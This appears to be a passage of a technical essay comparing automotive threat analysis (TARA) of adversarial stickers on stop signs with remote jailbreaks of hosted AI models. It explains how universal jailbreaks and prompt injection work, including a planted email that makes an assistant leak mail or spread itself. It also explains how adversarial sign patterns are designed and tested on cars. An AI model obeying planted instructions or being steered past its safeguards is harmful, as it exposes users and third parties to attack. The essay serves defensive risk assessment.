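# Attacker models for physical attacks on vehicle perception and remote jailbreaks of general-purpose AI

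## Two kinds of attack and how the car industry rates risk

Car makers use threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) to rate attacks on their vehicles' electronics and software. For each attack, engineers judge how easily someone could carry it out and how much harm would follow, then combine these into a risk value from 1 to 5. The value helps them decide which attacks to design against. Engineers developed TARA for things like brakes, keys and in-vehicle networks, but companies that run AI models need similar information about attacks on their own products. The easiest way to judge whether TARA would suit these companies is to compare two attacks, one that fools a car's cameras and one that gets an AI model past its own safeguards.

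### Perception attacks and jailbreaks

A perception attack is a change to the physical scene, or to a sensor's input, that makes a vehicle misread its surroundings. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 studies of such attacks, describes an automated car's software as a chain of perception, planning and control. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects. Planning predicts how those objects will move and chooses a path, and control steers, accelerates and brakes. Each stage treats the previous stage's output as correct, so a perception error can make the car steer or brake wrongly. A camera-based detector reports each object as a box in the image, with a label and a confidence score. If a printed pattern lowers a stop sign's score enough, the detector doesn't report the sign to the planner, although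 a person would still see it. Other attacks inject false points into a LiDAR's measurements, so that the car reacts to an obstacle that isn't there, or feed false signals to a radar. Most of the studies attack one sensor at a time, and *SoK* lists limited real-world testing among the field's main gaps.

A jailbreak is user input that gets an AI model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The jailbreaks discussed here target general-purpose models, which many people use for many tasks, such as the large language model behind a chatbot. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests and may also screen inputs and outputs with classifiers, monitor use and check accounts. The attacker doesn't alter these safeguards and changes only the model's input, typically by rewording or disguising a request until the model stops refusing. Some jailbreaks work for a single request, while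 a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, though researchers set different thresholds for "most".

Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking because a third party plants instructions in material that the model reads while working for its user, so the user is a victim rather than the attacker. Open-weight models also need separate treatment, because anyone can download their parameters and retrain them to stop refusing, which makes a jailbreak unnecessary.

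### The standard and the regulation

The current form of TARA comes from ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), a joint standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers. It covers the electrical and electronic systems of series-production vehicles from first concept to decommissioning. A company that follows it must set a cybersecurity policy, agree with its suppliers who does what, assess risks, verify the design against the resulting requirements, and keep looking for new weaknesses until support for the vehicle ends. The standard is voluntary and prescribes no particular technology.

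The legal duty comes from *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), one of the vehicle rules of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). A manufacturer that wants approval for a new type of vehicle needs a certificate for a cybersecurity management system that covers development, production and the years after production stops. The certificate is valid for at most three years. The manufacturer must also carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment of the vehicle type, put proportionate mitigations in place and test that they work. The approval authority checks the documents and tests a vehicle of that type, and it must refuse approval if the manufacturer left out any risk related to the threats listed in the regulation. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor for attacks and report at least once a year. If the reporting or the response is inadequate, the authority may withdraw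 the certificate.

*Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, describes the regulation's requirements as mapping closely to those of ISO/SAE 21434. But the regulation names the standard only in a footnote, as an example of what an authority's staff should know about. So although a manufacturer must assess risk, and a TARA is an accepted way to do it, the law does not require a TARA.

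The regulation's list of threats, in Annex 5, is also relevant to rating a perception attack. It includes interference with sensors and manipulation of the information they collect, such as using a magnet to disturb a gearbox sensor, but it does not mention altered road signs. UNECE pairs these entries with security controls on remote access and measures against unauthorized access, neither of which addresses paper stuck on a sign. The most relevant mitigation appears under another heading, where the annex suggests comparing data from different sources to detect manipulated sensor data. The manufacturer must still consider "any other relevant risk" and find another mitigation where the listed ones are not enough.

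SAE International's catalogue entry for the standard, *Road Vehicles* (2021), still lists the August 2021 edition as current. *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434* (2025), a talk by John Krzeszewski, who co-convenes the joint working group, sets out a plan to start work on the next edition in 2026 and spend three years or more on it, leaving the scope and structure unchanged. On that schedule, a new edition will not affect ratings made now under the 2021 text before about 2029. The regulation changes more often, in small steps. Supplement 3 took effect on 10 January 2025 and, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, extended the regulation to all category L vehicles, which include motorcycles and other light vehicles. Further proposals were under review in mid-2026, including one on converted vehicles listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026).

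A companion document, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, is late. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a lighter kind of standard that is valid for three years and can be extended once. This one develops two ideas, cybersecurity assurance levels and targeted attack feasibility. A cybersecurity assurance level sets how thorough the engineering work on a component must be. Targeted attack feasibility is the level to which countermeasures should reduce an attack's feasibility, and a car maker can use it to tell a supplier how strong its protection must be. *Updates on Activities in PWI 8475 CAL/TAF PAS, & PWI 8477 V&V* (Krzeszewski, 2024) lists three such targets, which are medium, low and very low.

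That talk gave October 2025 as the expected publication date. Five months after the talk, Wooderson (2025), in *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives*, expected publication in the first quarter of 2026. The German standards body's catalogue entry, DIN's *Road vehicles* (2026), lists a draft dated July 2026, and Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, described the document as under publication. A reviewer who finds an assurance level in a rating needs to know which text it comes from, because the annex to the 2021 standard has four levels and the draft that Krzeszewski described has three.

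### The steps of a TARA

Before the analysis starts, the team defines what it will assess, which the standard calls the *item*. An item is the component or components that carry out one function of the vehicle, such as braking. The team also writes down its assumptions, for instance that messages between components are encrypted.

The first activity is to identify assets, which are things of value with properties worth protecting, usually confidentiality, integrity or availability. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) gives the example of the integrity of the messages that control the brakes. If that integrity fails, the car may brake fully at high speed against the driver's wishes and collide with another vehicle, an outcome called a *damage scenario*. Next the team looks for *threat scenarios*, the possible causes of the failure, such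 as someone sending forged brake messages over the car's internal network.

The third step is impact rating. The team rates each damage scenario for its consequences to road users in four categories (safety, financial, operational and privacy), each as negligible, moderate, major or severe. Breier and Hou warn against letting a technique's cleverness influence the rating, since even a sophisticated laboratory attack has low impact if its target has little value.

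The team then identifies *attack paths*, the sets of deliberate actions that would bring about a threat scenario. It can work down from the attacker's goal through the ways of reaching it, or up from known weaknesses. The team gives each path an attack feasibility rating of very low, low, medium or high. The standard does not prescribe a rating method, but an annex gives three examples: adding up points for the effort the attack requires, using part of a common scoring system for software vulnerabilities, or considering only how remotely the attacker can work.

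The team derives the risk value from impact and feasibility, for example by looking it up in a grid. The last activity is treatment, in which the company avoids, reduces, shares or retains the risk. When it shares a risk, or retains one based on certain assumptions, it records the reasons as a *cybersecurity claim*, which it can monitor in case the assumptions stop holding. This makes seven activities, as Breier and Hou count them, while Abouelnaga and Jakobs count six because they leave out treatment. Abouelnaga and Jakobs also point out that the standard tells engineers what to do but not how to do it, and leaves even the meaning of the individual ratings open, so two careful teams can follow it and disagree.

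### Why the method rates effort and not frequency

This sequence includes no estimate of how often an attack will happen. ISO/SAE define risk in terms of attack feasibility and impact, and define feasibility as the ease of carrying out an attack path. People from safety engineering tend to find this odd because they are used to failure rates. A worn component fails more or less at random, so the records of many identical components give a usable rate, but an attacker makes a choice. itemis' *Attack Feasibility*, a software vendor's glossary entry and so not a weighty source, states the reason most clearly: attackers take the path that requires the least effort rather than acting at random.

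Effort is also easier to assess in advance than frequency. A vehicle still in development has no history of attacks, so any frequency would be a guess, and the count for an attack that nobody has worked out yet stays at zero until someone publishes the method. To assess effort, a team can try the attack, or read the work of people who have, and note the time, skill and equipment it took. The standard's example rule for combining paths follows from the same reasoning. Where several paths lead to one threat scenario, the scenario takes the rating of the easiest, because a sensible attacker would use that path.

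A high feasibility rating means that people who wanted to carry out the attack would find it easy. It doesn't measure how many such people there are, so it doesn't show that attacks are common. Abouelnaga and Jakobs blur this distinction by switching to the word "likelihood" when they reach the risk value, but a reviewer should not take that value for a probability. Leaving out the number of attackers probably matters little when one determined person has to repeat the attack by hand, but it could matter much more when thousands of people can use the same method in the same week.

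### Case A and Case B

In Case A, someone fixes a printed sticker or poster to a stop sign, and the perception software of passing cars then fails to report the sign. The attacker touches no car and enters no network. In Case B, someone has a universal jailbreak for a general-purpose model that runs on its developer's servers, and uses it over the internet to make the model assist cyberattacks that it would otherwise refuse to help with. Put into the vocabulary of a TARA, the two cases look like this:

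| | Case A: hidden stop sign | Case B: universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Item | The car's perception function | The hosted model with its safeguards |
| Asset and property | Integrity of the list of objects that perception passes to planning | Integrity of the safeguards against assisting cyberattacks |
| Damage scenario | A car enters a junction without stopping and hits someone | A third party suffers a cyberattack that the model assisted |
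| Threat scenario | Perception leaves out a sign that is there | The model assists with a request it should refuse |
| Attack path | Design a pattern, print it, fix it to the sign | Find a method, get access to the model, send the requests, use the answers |

Filling in the table takes some interpretation. In Case A, the camera works correctly and accurately records a sign with something stuck to it. The attack compromises the integrity of the object list that the software derives from the image. An analyst who lists the image itself as the asset will find no tampering and may drop the attack at the first step. Feasibility needs similar care. Breier and Hou's method covers physical attacks on a car's electronics but excludes sensor spoofing, because such attacks need their own interpretation of feasibility.

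ISO/SAE defines a damage scenario as an adverse consequence that involves a vehicle and affects a road user. Case B fits this definition poorly because it has no vehicle or road user. The closest equivalent to the road user is the owner of the computer under attack, who may never have used the model.

The two cases also seem to be opposites in a way that should settle their ratings. The attacker in Case A has to be at one junction and endangers only the people who pass through it, whereas the attacker in Case B can be anywhere and can share the method with any number of others as text. If that contrast holds, Case A should rate low for feasibility and cause limited harm, while Case B should rate high on both counts. The simplest of the standard's three example methods seems to support this, since it rates feasibility as high for an attack over a network and very low for one that needs physical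 access.

This claim still needs testing, and both halves of it have an apparent weakness. The pattern for a sticker is a file that anyone can send and print, and many cars may run the same perception software. A jailbreak is easy to copy, but every use in Case B passes through servers that the developer owns, can monitor, and can change for all users at once.

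## Deciding who the attacker is

Before a team can rate Case A or Case B, it needs an attacker model, which is a statement of who attacks and with what access, knowledge, resources and goal. The same act can be easy for one person and nearly impossible for another. A car's owner can remove a control unit and work on it for weeks, while a stranger would have to remove it and put it back unnoticed, which Breier and Hou consider rarely practical.

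The attacker model depends mostly on four things: who supplies the input, what access that person already has, whom the system serves, and who suffers the harm. The table lists these for Case A, Case B, a prompt injection, and an owner who tampers with their own car.

| | Stranger alters a road sign | Third party plants instructions in a document | Owner tampers with own car | User jailbreaks a model |
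|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the input? | The stranger, through the scene that the cameras record | Whoever wrote or edited the document | The owner, through the car's hardware or internal network | The user, in the prompt |
| What access do they already have? | A public road, but no access to the car | Control of something the model will read | The whole car, for as long as they like | An account that lets them send requests |
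| Whom does the system serve? | The people in the car | The user who asked the model to read the document | The owner | The user |
| Who suffers the harm? | People in and around the car | Often the user | Other road users, a later buyer or the manufacturer | People outside the conversation |

In the last two columns, the attacker is the person the system serves. This limits the company's defenses, because it can treat everything a stranger supplies as suspect, but doing the same to its customers would spoil the product.

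### Five profiles

Breier and Hou offer five attacker profiles that address the question about access. They wrote them for physical attacks on a car's control units, but each has a rough counterpart among people who might attack a hosted model. The last column below extends their list.

| Profile | Access to the car's component | Rough counterpart for a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| A1, owner or keeper | Own vehicle without time limit; can buy spare units | A user with an account |
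| A2, workshop | Authorized access for hours or days, with tools | A customer whom the developer allows to retrain a copy of the model |
| A3, unauthorized third party | The victim's vehicle for minutes or hours | Someone who can edit material that the model reads |
| A4, analyst with a donor unit | A unit of the same type from the parts market, in a laboratory, without time limit | Someone who works out a method on an open-weight model and then tries it on the hosted one |
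| A5, remote attacker with code execution | No physical access; only what software in the car can reach | An intruder in the developer's own systems |

The match for A4 is imperfect. A donor unit is the same product as the target, so a secret that all units share can be read from either. An open-weight model is a different model from the hosted one, so an attack method developed on it may fail on the hosted model, though sometimes it works on both. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) describes attack text that researchers computed on one model and that also worked on others. This makes open-weight models a practical starting point for attacks on closed ones.

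A reviewer should watch for a team that classifies jailbreakers as A5 attackers because both work remotely. An A5 attacker already runs code on the vehicle, so they have broken in somewhere. Someone who jailbreaks a hosted model doesn't need to break in because the developer gave them an account, and in that respect they resemble the vehicle's owner.

The stranger with the sticker fits none of the five attacker types. A3 comes closest, but an A3 attacker handles the victim's car, and the stranger never touches it. The sticker's designer may well be an A4 analyst who tests patterns on a purchased perception unit. Since the designer and the person who puts the sticker up may be different people, Case A needs two entries in the attacker model, one for each.

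The team declares the profiles when it defines the item. For each damage scenario, Breier and Hou then take the profile with the widest access among those that could cause the damage, and use it to set the *window of opportunity*, the standard's term for the kind and duration of access an attacker needs. Leaving out a profile can therefore make an attack look harder than it is. In all ten published hardware attacks they examined, the researchers had the units in their own hands, as an owner or a donor-unit analyst would. Breier and Hou picked the ten studies for their purpose, and researchers usually buy what they test, so the count isn't evidence of what criminals do. It does mean that published evidence usually describes an attacker with unlimited access, and a team rating an attack by a stranger has to adjust for that.

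### When the owner is the attacker

Breier and Hou warn that analysts easily overlook the owner as an attacker. The impact rating covers consequences for road users, so a person who tampers with their own car seems to harm nobody included in the rating. Breier and Hou argue that this reasoning fails when the damage reaches other people, as with a defeated speed limiter, tampered emission controls, a falsified odometer or a disabled safety monitor. It also fails when the company has added impact categories for its own assets, which the standard allows.

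Odometer tampering harms the buyer, who pays too much for a car with more wear than its display shows. Tampered emission controls harm anyone who breathes the exhaust, including people who aren't on the road, so a team that reads "road user" strictly may have trouble classifying them. For the speed limiter, Breier and Hou give an example in which the owner fires an electromagnetic pulse at the chip in the engine's control unit while it checks a password, gets past the check and rewrites the limit. They assume a major impact and, because nobody has tested whether the chip resists such pulses, a high feasibility, which gives a risk value of 4. If the team rates feasibility only by how remotely the attacker can work, the same attack gets a 1. The car is a representative example, not a real product, so the size of the gap is illustrative.

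Owners also attack their cars to get features they haven't paid for. In *Jailbreaking an Electric Vehicle in 2023*, Werling, Kühnapfel and colleagues (2023) presented an attack on a Tesla's infotainment computer and listed reasons for wanting one: curiosity, replacing the software, and activating features that the manufacturer has locked in software. The attack briefly disturbs a chip's power supply, which requires physical access to the car. The Washington Times (2023) quoted Werling as saying "we're actually the insider, we own the car". The locked feature was rear-seat heating, which cost $300. This attack harms only the manufacturer, so a TARA that considers only harm to road users would give it negligible impact or leave it out.

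A more serious version concerns Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance feature, which regulators in many countries have not approved. South Korea allows it on American-built Teslas but not Chinese-built ones. In October 2026, Seoul police referred 80 people to prosecutors for activating it with unauthorized devices, according to Seoul Shinmun's *테슬라 ‘FSD’ 비인가 장치에 불법 제작까지…80명 무더기 송치* (2026). Some had bought a device abroad and others had built one from open-source instructions. The police seized 21 devices. Loynds (2026), in *South Korea Is Cracking Down On Tesla Users Using This Dangerous Mod*, traces one version, which runs on a $20 circuit board, to a Dutch developer who published the code on GitHub. Loynds also repeats an unsourced estimate that 100,000 owners in China have unlocked the feature.

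Even if that estimate is far too high, the case shows that a physical attack can spread widely, which weakens an assumption behind the comparison of Case A with Case B. The attack requires physical access to a car, but each owner already has it, and the method is shared as a file.

Other owners leave the feature as it is and defeat the system that checks whether the driver is watching the road. *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) describes people who post videos of themselves sleeping, gaming or watching television while the car drives. This is the disabled safety monitor on Breier and Hou's list, and it endangers everyone nearby as well as the driver.

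### Malicious users and malicious third parties

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023), an early paper on attacks against language models, makes a similar distinction between a malicious user and a malicious third party. The malicious user writes a prompt that makes the model produce what its developer wants it to withhold, such as instructions for building a bomb. The malicious third party never talks to the model directly. For example, if an honest user has an assistant that reads and writes their email, the third party can send a message containing instructions that make the assistant leak the user's mail.

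Carlini and colleagues point out that a malicious user doesn't need stealth, while an attack by a third party may have to meet stricter constraints. In the email example, this is because a user who notices the planted text can delete it. NIST therefore lists ways to hide this text, such as putting it in parts of a document that people don't see. Someone who alters a road sign has a similar problem, since a driver who notices the sticker can still brake.

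A jailbreaker has no victim in the conversation to hide from, but may still need stealth because the developer can monitor the conversation and close the account. Tesla owners who unlock restricted self-driving are in the same position. Tom's Hardware's *South Korea clamps down on Tesla drivers for unlocking restricted full self-driving* reports that suspects traded tips on hiding the logs that record an activation. An attacker model should therefore name whoever the attacker has to hide from, if anyone.

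NIST's taxonomy keeps this distinction and links it to the access each attacker needs. In a *direct prompting attack*, such as a jailbreak, the attacker is the system's primary user and needs only *query access*, the ability to send requests. An *indirect prompt injection* requires *resource control*, the ability to change something the model will read, such as a web page. NIST notes that the primary user is in many cases the victim of this second kind of attack. It is possible because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, and NIST compares it to SQL injection, where a visitor enters database commands into a website's form.

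NIST's taxonomy also uses the term "direct prompt injection" for a user's attempt to override the instructions that an application's designer gave the model. Under the definitions used here, that user is not a prompt injector because no third party is involved, so anyone citing a figure for "prompt injection" should check who supplied the text. NIST also notes that a third party can put a jailbreak inside planted text. The wording of an attack therefore doesn't identify the attacker. The same paragraph can be a jailbreak when a user types it and part of a prompt injection when it arrives in an email.

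NIST also sorts attacks by goal. It adds *misuse enablement*, which means deliberately circumventing the owner's restrictions on how a system is used, to the usual three goals of breaking availability, integrity or privacy. A TARA has no such category, so Case B had to be listed in the earlier table as a loss of integrity of the safeguards, even though the model may be working well from the user's point of view.

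Some research on hostile inputs doesn't assume an attacker. Carlini and colleagues give two reasons for studying such inputs: to defend against real adversaries, and to learn how badly a system can behave in the worst case. As an example of the second, researchers may want to test a self-driving car against adversarial situations even if they doubt that anyone would try to cause a crash. The paper's own experiments on language models were mainly for this second purpose. Such a paper can show that a failure is possible, but a team that cites it in a TARA has to define the attacker itself.

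### What changes when the user is the adversary

Much of automotive security consists of restricting access, but the developer of a hosted model sells access to the system it has to protect. That access is limited. Carlini and colleagues explain that a chatbot's user writes only their own messages and can't alter the markers the application uses to separate those messages from the model's replies. But the service consists of acting on the user's text. A developer can try to defend against prompt injection by stripping out instructions that arrive in third-party material, or by training the model to give them less authority than the user's. Neither defence works against the user, because the model is there to follow the user's instructions.

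The remaining option is to judge each request, but honest and hostile users can send exactly the same words. Someone who asks a model to find weaknesses in a program may maintain that program or may be planning to break into a company that runs it. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to its Claude Fable 5 model by risk. It prohibits the worst and treats the safest as benign, and it divides the dual-use requests in between into a high-risk and a low-risk group. *Dual use* means that the same capability serves attackers and defenders. The high-risk group includes penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its systems, and writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a weakness. Anthropic says that who is doing the work, and under what authorization, separates the legitimate case from the harmful one.

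The text of a request doesn't reliably show whether the user is a hired tester or a thief, since either can write that the client has agreed. However accurate a classifier becomes, it can't distinguish two people who typed the same thing if it sees only the request. Telling them apart requires knowing more about the user. NIST suggests vetting or identity checks for this purpose, along with monitoring and the threat of losing access.

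Until a developer can tell attackers from other users, refusing the attacker means refusing other people too. For Fable 5, Anthropic expected to block high-risk dual-use requests from everyone until it had better controls for admitting "known good actors". Its classifiers also block a band of benign and low-risk requests out of caution. Anthropic calls this band the *safety margin* and made it wider than for earlier models. A wider margin lets fewer dangerous requests through but blocks more legitimate ones.

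Perception software faces a similar trade-off. If engineers lower the confidence score at which the detector reports a stop sign, the car misses fewer altered signs but stops more often for signs that aren't there. A second sensor or a map can help tell real signs from phantom ones because they differ physically, but an extra sensor can't show whether a prompt's author has permission.

In Case B, stricter safeguards lower the attack's feasibility and so its risk value. The calculation leaves out the burden these safeguards place on honest users, because impact covers only the harm that an attack causes. The team has to record that burden when it decides on treatment, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get the best rating.

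### Whether this is new

Older security methods already had to treat the owner as a possible attacker, both in owner tampering and in copy protection. A publisher that sells a film on an encrypted disc is protecting the film from the buyer, yet the buyer's own machine must contain everything needed to decrypt the film in order to play it.

The harm that refusals do to legitimate users isn't new either. Copy protection on a disc also stops a buyer from making a backup. Car makers face the same problem with debug interfaces, which give engineers direct access to a control unit's memory. Workshops may need them for service, but attackers use them to read out secrets. Breier and Hou advise permanently disabling an interface if nobody needs it after the car leaves the factory, and requiring authentication if somebody does. Anthropic's plan to allow high-risk requests from known good actors follows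 the same reasoning.

The precedents differ when legitimate and illegitimate requests are identical. Two Korean drivers may press the same button on the same road, one legally and one not, but Tesla can tell them apart because the legality depends on where it built the car. Copy protection is closer to the AI case, because making a backup and making a copy to sell are the same operation, and the purpose can't be determined from the disc. But a publisher has only that one operation to block or allow. A general-purpose model receives requests of every kind, in wording nobody has anticipated, so its developers need safeguards that distinguish requests by their likely purpose. Users have been treated as adversaries before, but having to guess the intentions of so many of them from text alone seems new.

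AI developers have an advantage because a jailbreaker has only an account, whereas a car owner or disc buyer physically has the product. Connected cars are narrowing this gap. Electrek's *Tesla cracks down on FSD hacking devices, remotely shuts down access* reports that Tesla detected unlocking devices that sell for about €500 and permanently removed Full Self-Driving from the cars, much as an AI developer might ban an account. A car that never connects to its manufacturer is more like an open-weight model, which its developer cannot recall.

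### Which attacks to compare

By these answers, prompt injection is the closer match to a perception attack. In both, an outsider alters input that the system processes for its user, and the user is a likely victim who wants the attack to fail as much as the manufacturer or developer does. If a vehicle uses a model that can read text, instructions written on a road sign would be both a prompt injection and a perception attack. Unlike a sticker, though, injected text can spread from one user to others. NIST describes an email containing instructions for an assistant to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list.

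A jailbreak is more like owner tampering, because the attacker is an authorized user who wants the system to do more than its maker permits. Much or all of the harm may fall on people who had no part in that decision. The attacker model should already list these people, although rating the harm to them is a question of impact.

Case A and Case B therefore differ in two ways. One is a physical attack by an outsider, and the other is a remote attack by a user. If their ratings are far apart, a reviewer can't tell from these two cases alone which difference is responsible. To find out, the reviewer can also rate the other two situations. Owner tampering is physical and comes from a user, while prompt injection is usually remote and comes from an outsider, so each differs from Case B in only one way.

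## What an attack on a car's perception requires

The attacker model for Case A has separate entries for the person who designs the sticker and the person who puts it on the sign. To rate the attack, a team needs evidence of what each person must know, own and do. Most of this evidence comes from academic experiments, and few of those experiments used a car that people can buy.

### From a pattern to a missed sign

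Car makers don't publish their perception software, so the designer usually works on a *substitute model*, a detector that anyone can download and that may react to images similarly. The designer can calculate how a small change to each pixel would change this model's confidence score for a stop sign. A program then adjusts the pattern in many small steps until the score is too low for the detector to report the sign.

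A pattern tuned on a single photograph tends to stop working once the camera moves. To prevent this, designers use *expectation over transformation*. At each step, a program renders the pattern at many distances and angles and in different light, then keeps the changes that work best on average. Printing also limits the pattern, because a printer can't reproduce every color on a screen.

In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) designed a pattern that covers a whole car and is meant to hide it from software that combines the views of several cameras. They made 2,500 simulated images, optimized the pattern for about 20 hours on one high-end graphics processor, printed it and stuck it on a full-size Audi. Research models not used in the design then missed the car in 51.18% of the cases where they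 had detected it in normal paint. The 20 hours don't include inventing the method, which is the job of the *first attacker*, the person who discovers an attack. A *follower*, who repeats a known attack, can start from the code that Lyu and colleagues published.

Someone then has to reach the sign, attach the sticker without being stopped, and leave it there until a suitable car comes along. Even then, a missed sign may do no harm. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 121 papers and concludes that sign errors lead to braking or collisions only in carefully designed scenarios, in which the car also has no map data showing the sign. For Case A to cause harm, another road user must be in the junction at the wrong moment, and both the driver and the car's obstacle detection must fail to react in time. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks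 on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that made a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time had no effect on a complete driving system with tracking, planning and control.

### The test on four commercial cars

The best evidence on production cars comes from Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), who presented *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. They borrowed or rented four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. Two of the models recognize stop signs and three recognize speed limit signs, including one that recognizes both.

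The team chose three published methods for hiding signs, all of which had worked on models other than the ones used to design them. None of the original papers came with code, so the team rebuilt the methods with help from their inventors. It used two substitute models for each method, which gave six patterns per type of sign. The team tested these patterns on five pairings of a car and a sign it could recognize, for a total of 30 combinations, and did three drives for each.

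| Method | Success on unfamiliar models in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the commercial cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The other 28 combinations had no effect in any run. Both successful attacks targeted the stop sign function of the same car model and worked in all three runs. The method with the best published record failed in every run, although its inventors had reported fooling a commercial car.

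One model in the study missed the stop sign every time with either of two sticker patterns, and the others never missed a sign, so 6.67% is not the chance that a sticker works on any given model. A team rating the vulnerable model should assume that an attacker will find a working pattern, since trying six was enough here. For the other models, the study shows only that these six patterns failed, and a better one might work. The researchers kept the results for individual models anonymous but reported them to the manufacturers, so a reviewer at one of those companies can ask for them.

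The test conditions limit the findings further. Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure, on sunny afternoons. They counted an attack as successful if the car's display didn't show the sign when the driver needed it, so the study doesn't show a car driving through a junction. They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate seems generous, because it includes all sales of five brands, while the team tested one model from each of four brands.

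### Why a remembered sign matters

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars were storing detected signs in memory. To test this, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. In every run, three of the four models still responded as though the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking drops an object it no longer detects within about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position.

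Because the car remembers a sign after a single detection during the approach, hiding a sign becomes harder and faking one becomes easier. Suppose the approach consists of $m$ stretches, each long enough for the car to memorize a sign, and a pattern fools the detector in any one stretch with probability $x$. The chance of hiding a real sign for the whole approach is then $x^m$, while the chance of making a false one appear at least once is $1-(1-x)^m$. With $x$ at 50% and five stretches, hiding succeeds about 3% of the time and faking about 97%. Most earlier papers averaged success over all camera frames, which would give 50% for both.

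When Wang and colleagues applied this correction to printed patterns, RP2's success at hiding a stop sign fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, even against the model used to design it. The pattern worked almost perfectly beyond 20 meters but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 meters, where the car would usually detect the sign. Detection at that range may come too late, because a car at 30 mph covers 10 meters in about three-quarters of a second and can't stop at the line. The attack still counts as a failure under the corrected measure.

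Memory doesn't fully explain the results on the real cars either. The one car model without it resisted all six stop sign patterns, and the model that two patterns fooled has memory. The formula also treats each stretch as an independent chance, but the real cars gave the same result in every run.

A newer test on commercial cars fits the prediction that false signs are easier. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to make patterns that look like logos or graffiti to people but like a specific traffic sign to the software. The patterns succeeded 97% of the time on cars from two leading brands, with two types of sign. They also caused an unnecessary emergency stop in every run of a separate simulation of a full driving system. The gap between 97% and 6.67% suggests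 that a team rating Case A should list the false sign as a separate threat scenario, probably with a higher feasibility. It doesn't show that attacks improved fifteenfold in a year, because the studies had different goals and used different patterns.

### What published attacks assume

A team that relies on other papers needs to check how much the attacker in each one knew. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the target model's full design and parameters. In a *black-box* attack, they know neither and must use patterns made on other models or watch how the system responds. In a *gray-box* attack, they have partial knowledge, such as the design but not the parameters.

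Khan and colleagues found that black-box attacks are mostly limited to cameras, while attacks on LiDAR and radar tend to assume white-box knowledge. Zhang and colleagues found that many studies assume white-box access and that black-box versions usually work less well. Some assumptions are hard to believe. For example, one attack they reviewed fine-tunes false satellite positioning signals using the victim's LiDAR image, which an outsider is unlikely to have.

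White-box results are still useful because they show what an attacker could do after obtaining the software. But the team then has to explain, as a step in the attack path, how the attacker would get it. Wang and colleagues know of no generally effective way to reverse-engineer commercial sign recognition. An attacker may not need one, since anyone who can rent the right car can test patterns on it. Testing 14 signs three times each took the researchers a little over two hours per car.

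Only 15 of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed include real-world testing, and even fewer cover a range of weather and light. Most of the others rely on simulators or recorded driving data. Zhang and colleagues counted 59 attacks on object detection or localization. Researchers had tested only four of them against *sensor fusion*, which combines data from several sensors. An attack that hides an object from the camera may fail if LiDAR still detects it. LiDAR is less of an obstacle in Case A than in attacks that hide a car or pedestrian, because it can detect a sign but can't easily read it. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that 12 of the 13 brands with sign recognition use anything but the camera for it.

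### Why not just remove the sign?

Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, object that this line of work assumes an oddly restrained attacker. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it down. These attacks require no knowledge of machine learning and work in any light, from any angle and against every model, whereas a subtle pattern takes expertise and may not work on the target car. Signs also blow over in the wind, so designers must make cars that cope with a missing stop sign even if nobody tampers with the signs.

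Gilmer and colleagues concede that a less noticeable attack can be easier to deny and can last longer before anyone finds it. A missing sign affects human drivers too, so one of them may report it, but if a sticker fools only software, people keep stopping as usual and may see no reason to complain. Ma and colleagues add that an attacker can create a false sign without touching a real one, by putting the pattern on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a vehicle. They argue that a pattern resembling an ordinary logo breaks no traffic rule.

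The objection seems right about an attacker who wants to cause one crash at one junction and doesn't mind leaving obvious damage. It is weaker for someone who wants to affect only automated cars, or to go unnoticed for weeks. It also matters for a TARA. A removed sign doesn't fit Case A's threat scenario, because perception is right to report no sign, but the damage scenario is the same. If the team leaves removal out, it may spend money on making the detector resist stickers while the car remains just as exposed to someone who covers the sign with a bag. Map data that includes stop signs would help against both stickers and removal.

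### Does the attack stay local?

Putting up stickers doesn't scale well, since every additional sign requires another visit, but a follower can easily copy the pattern itself.

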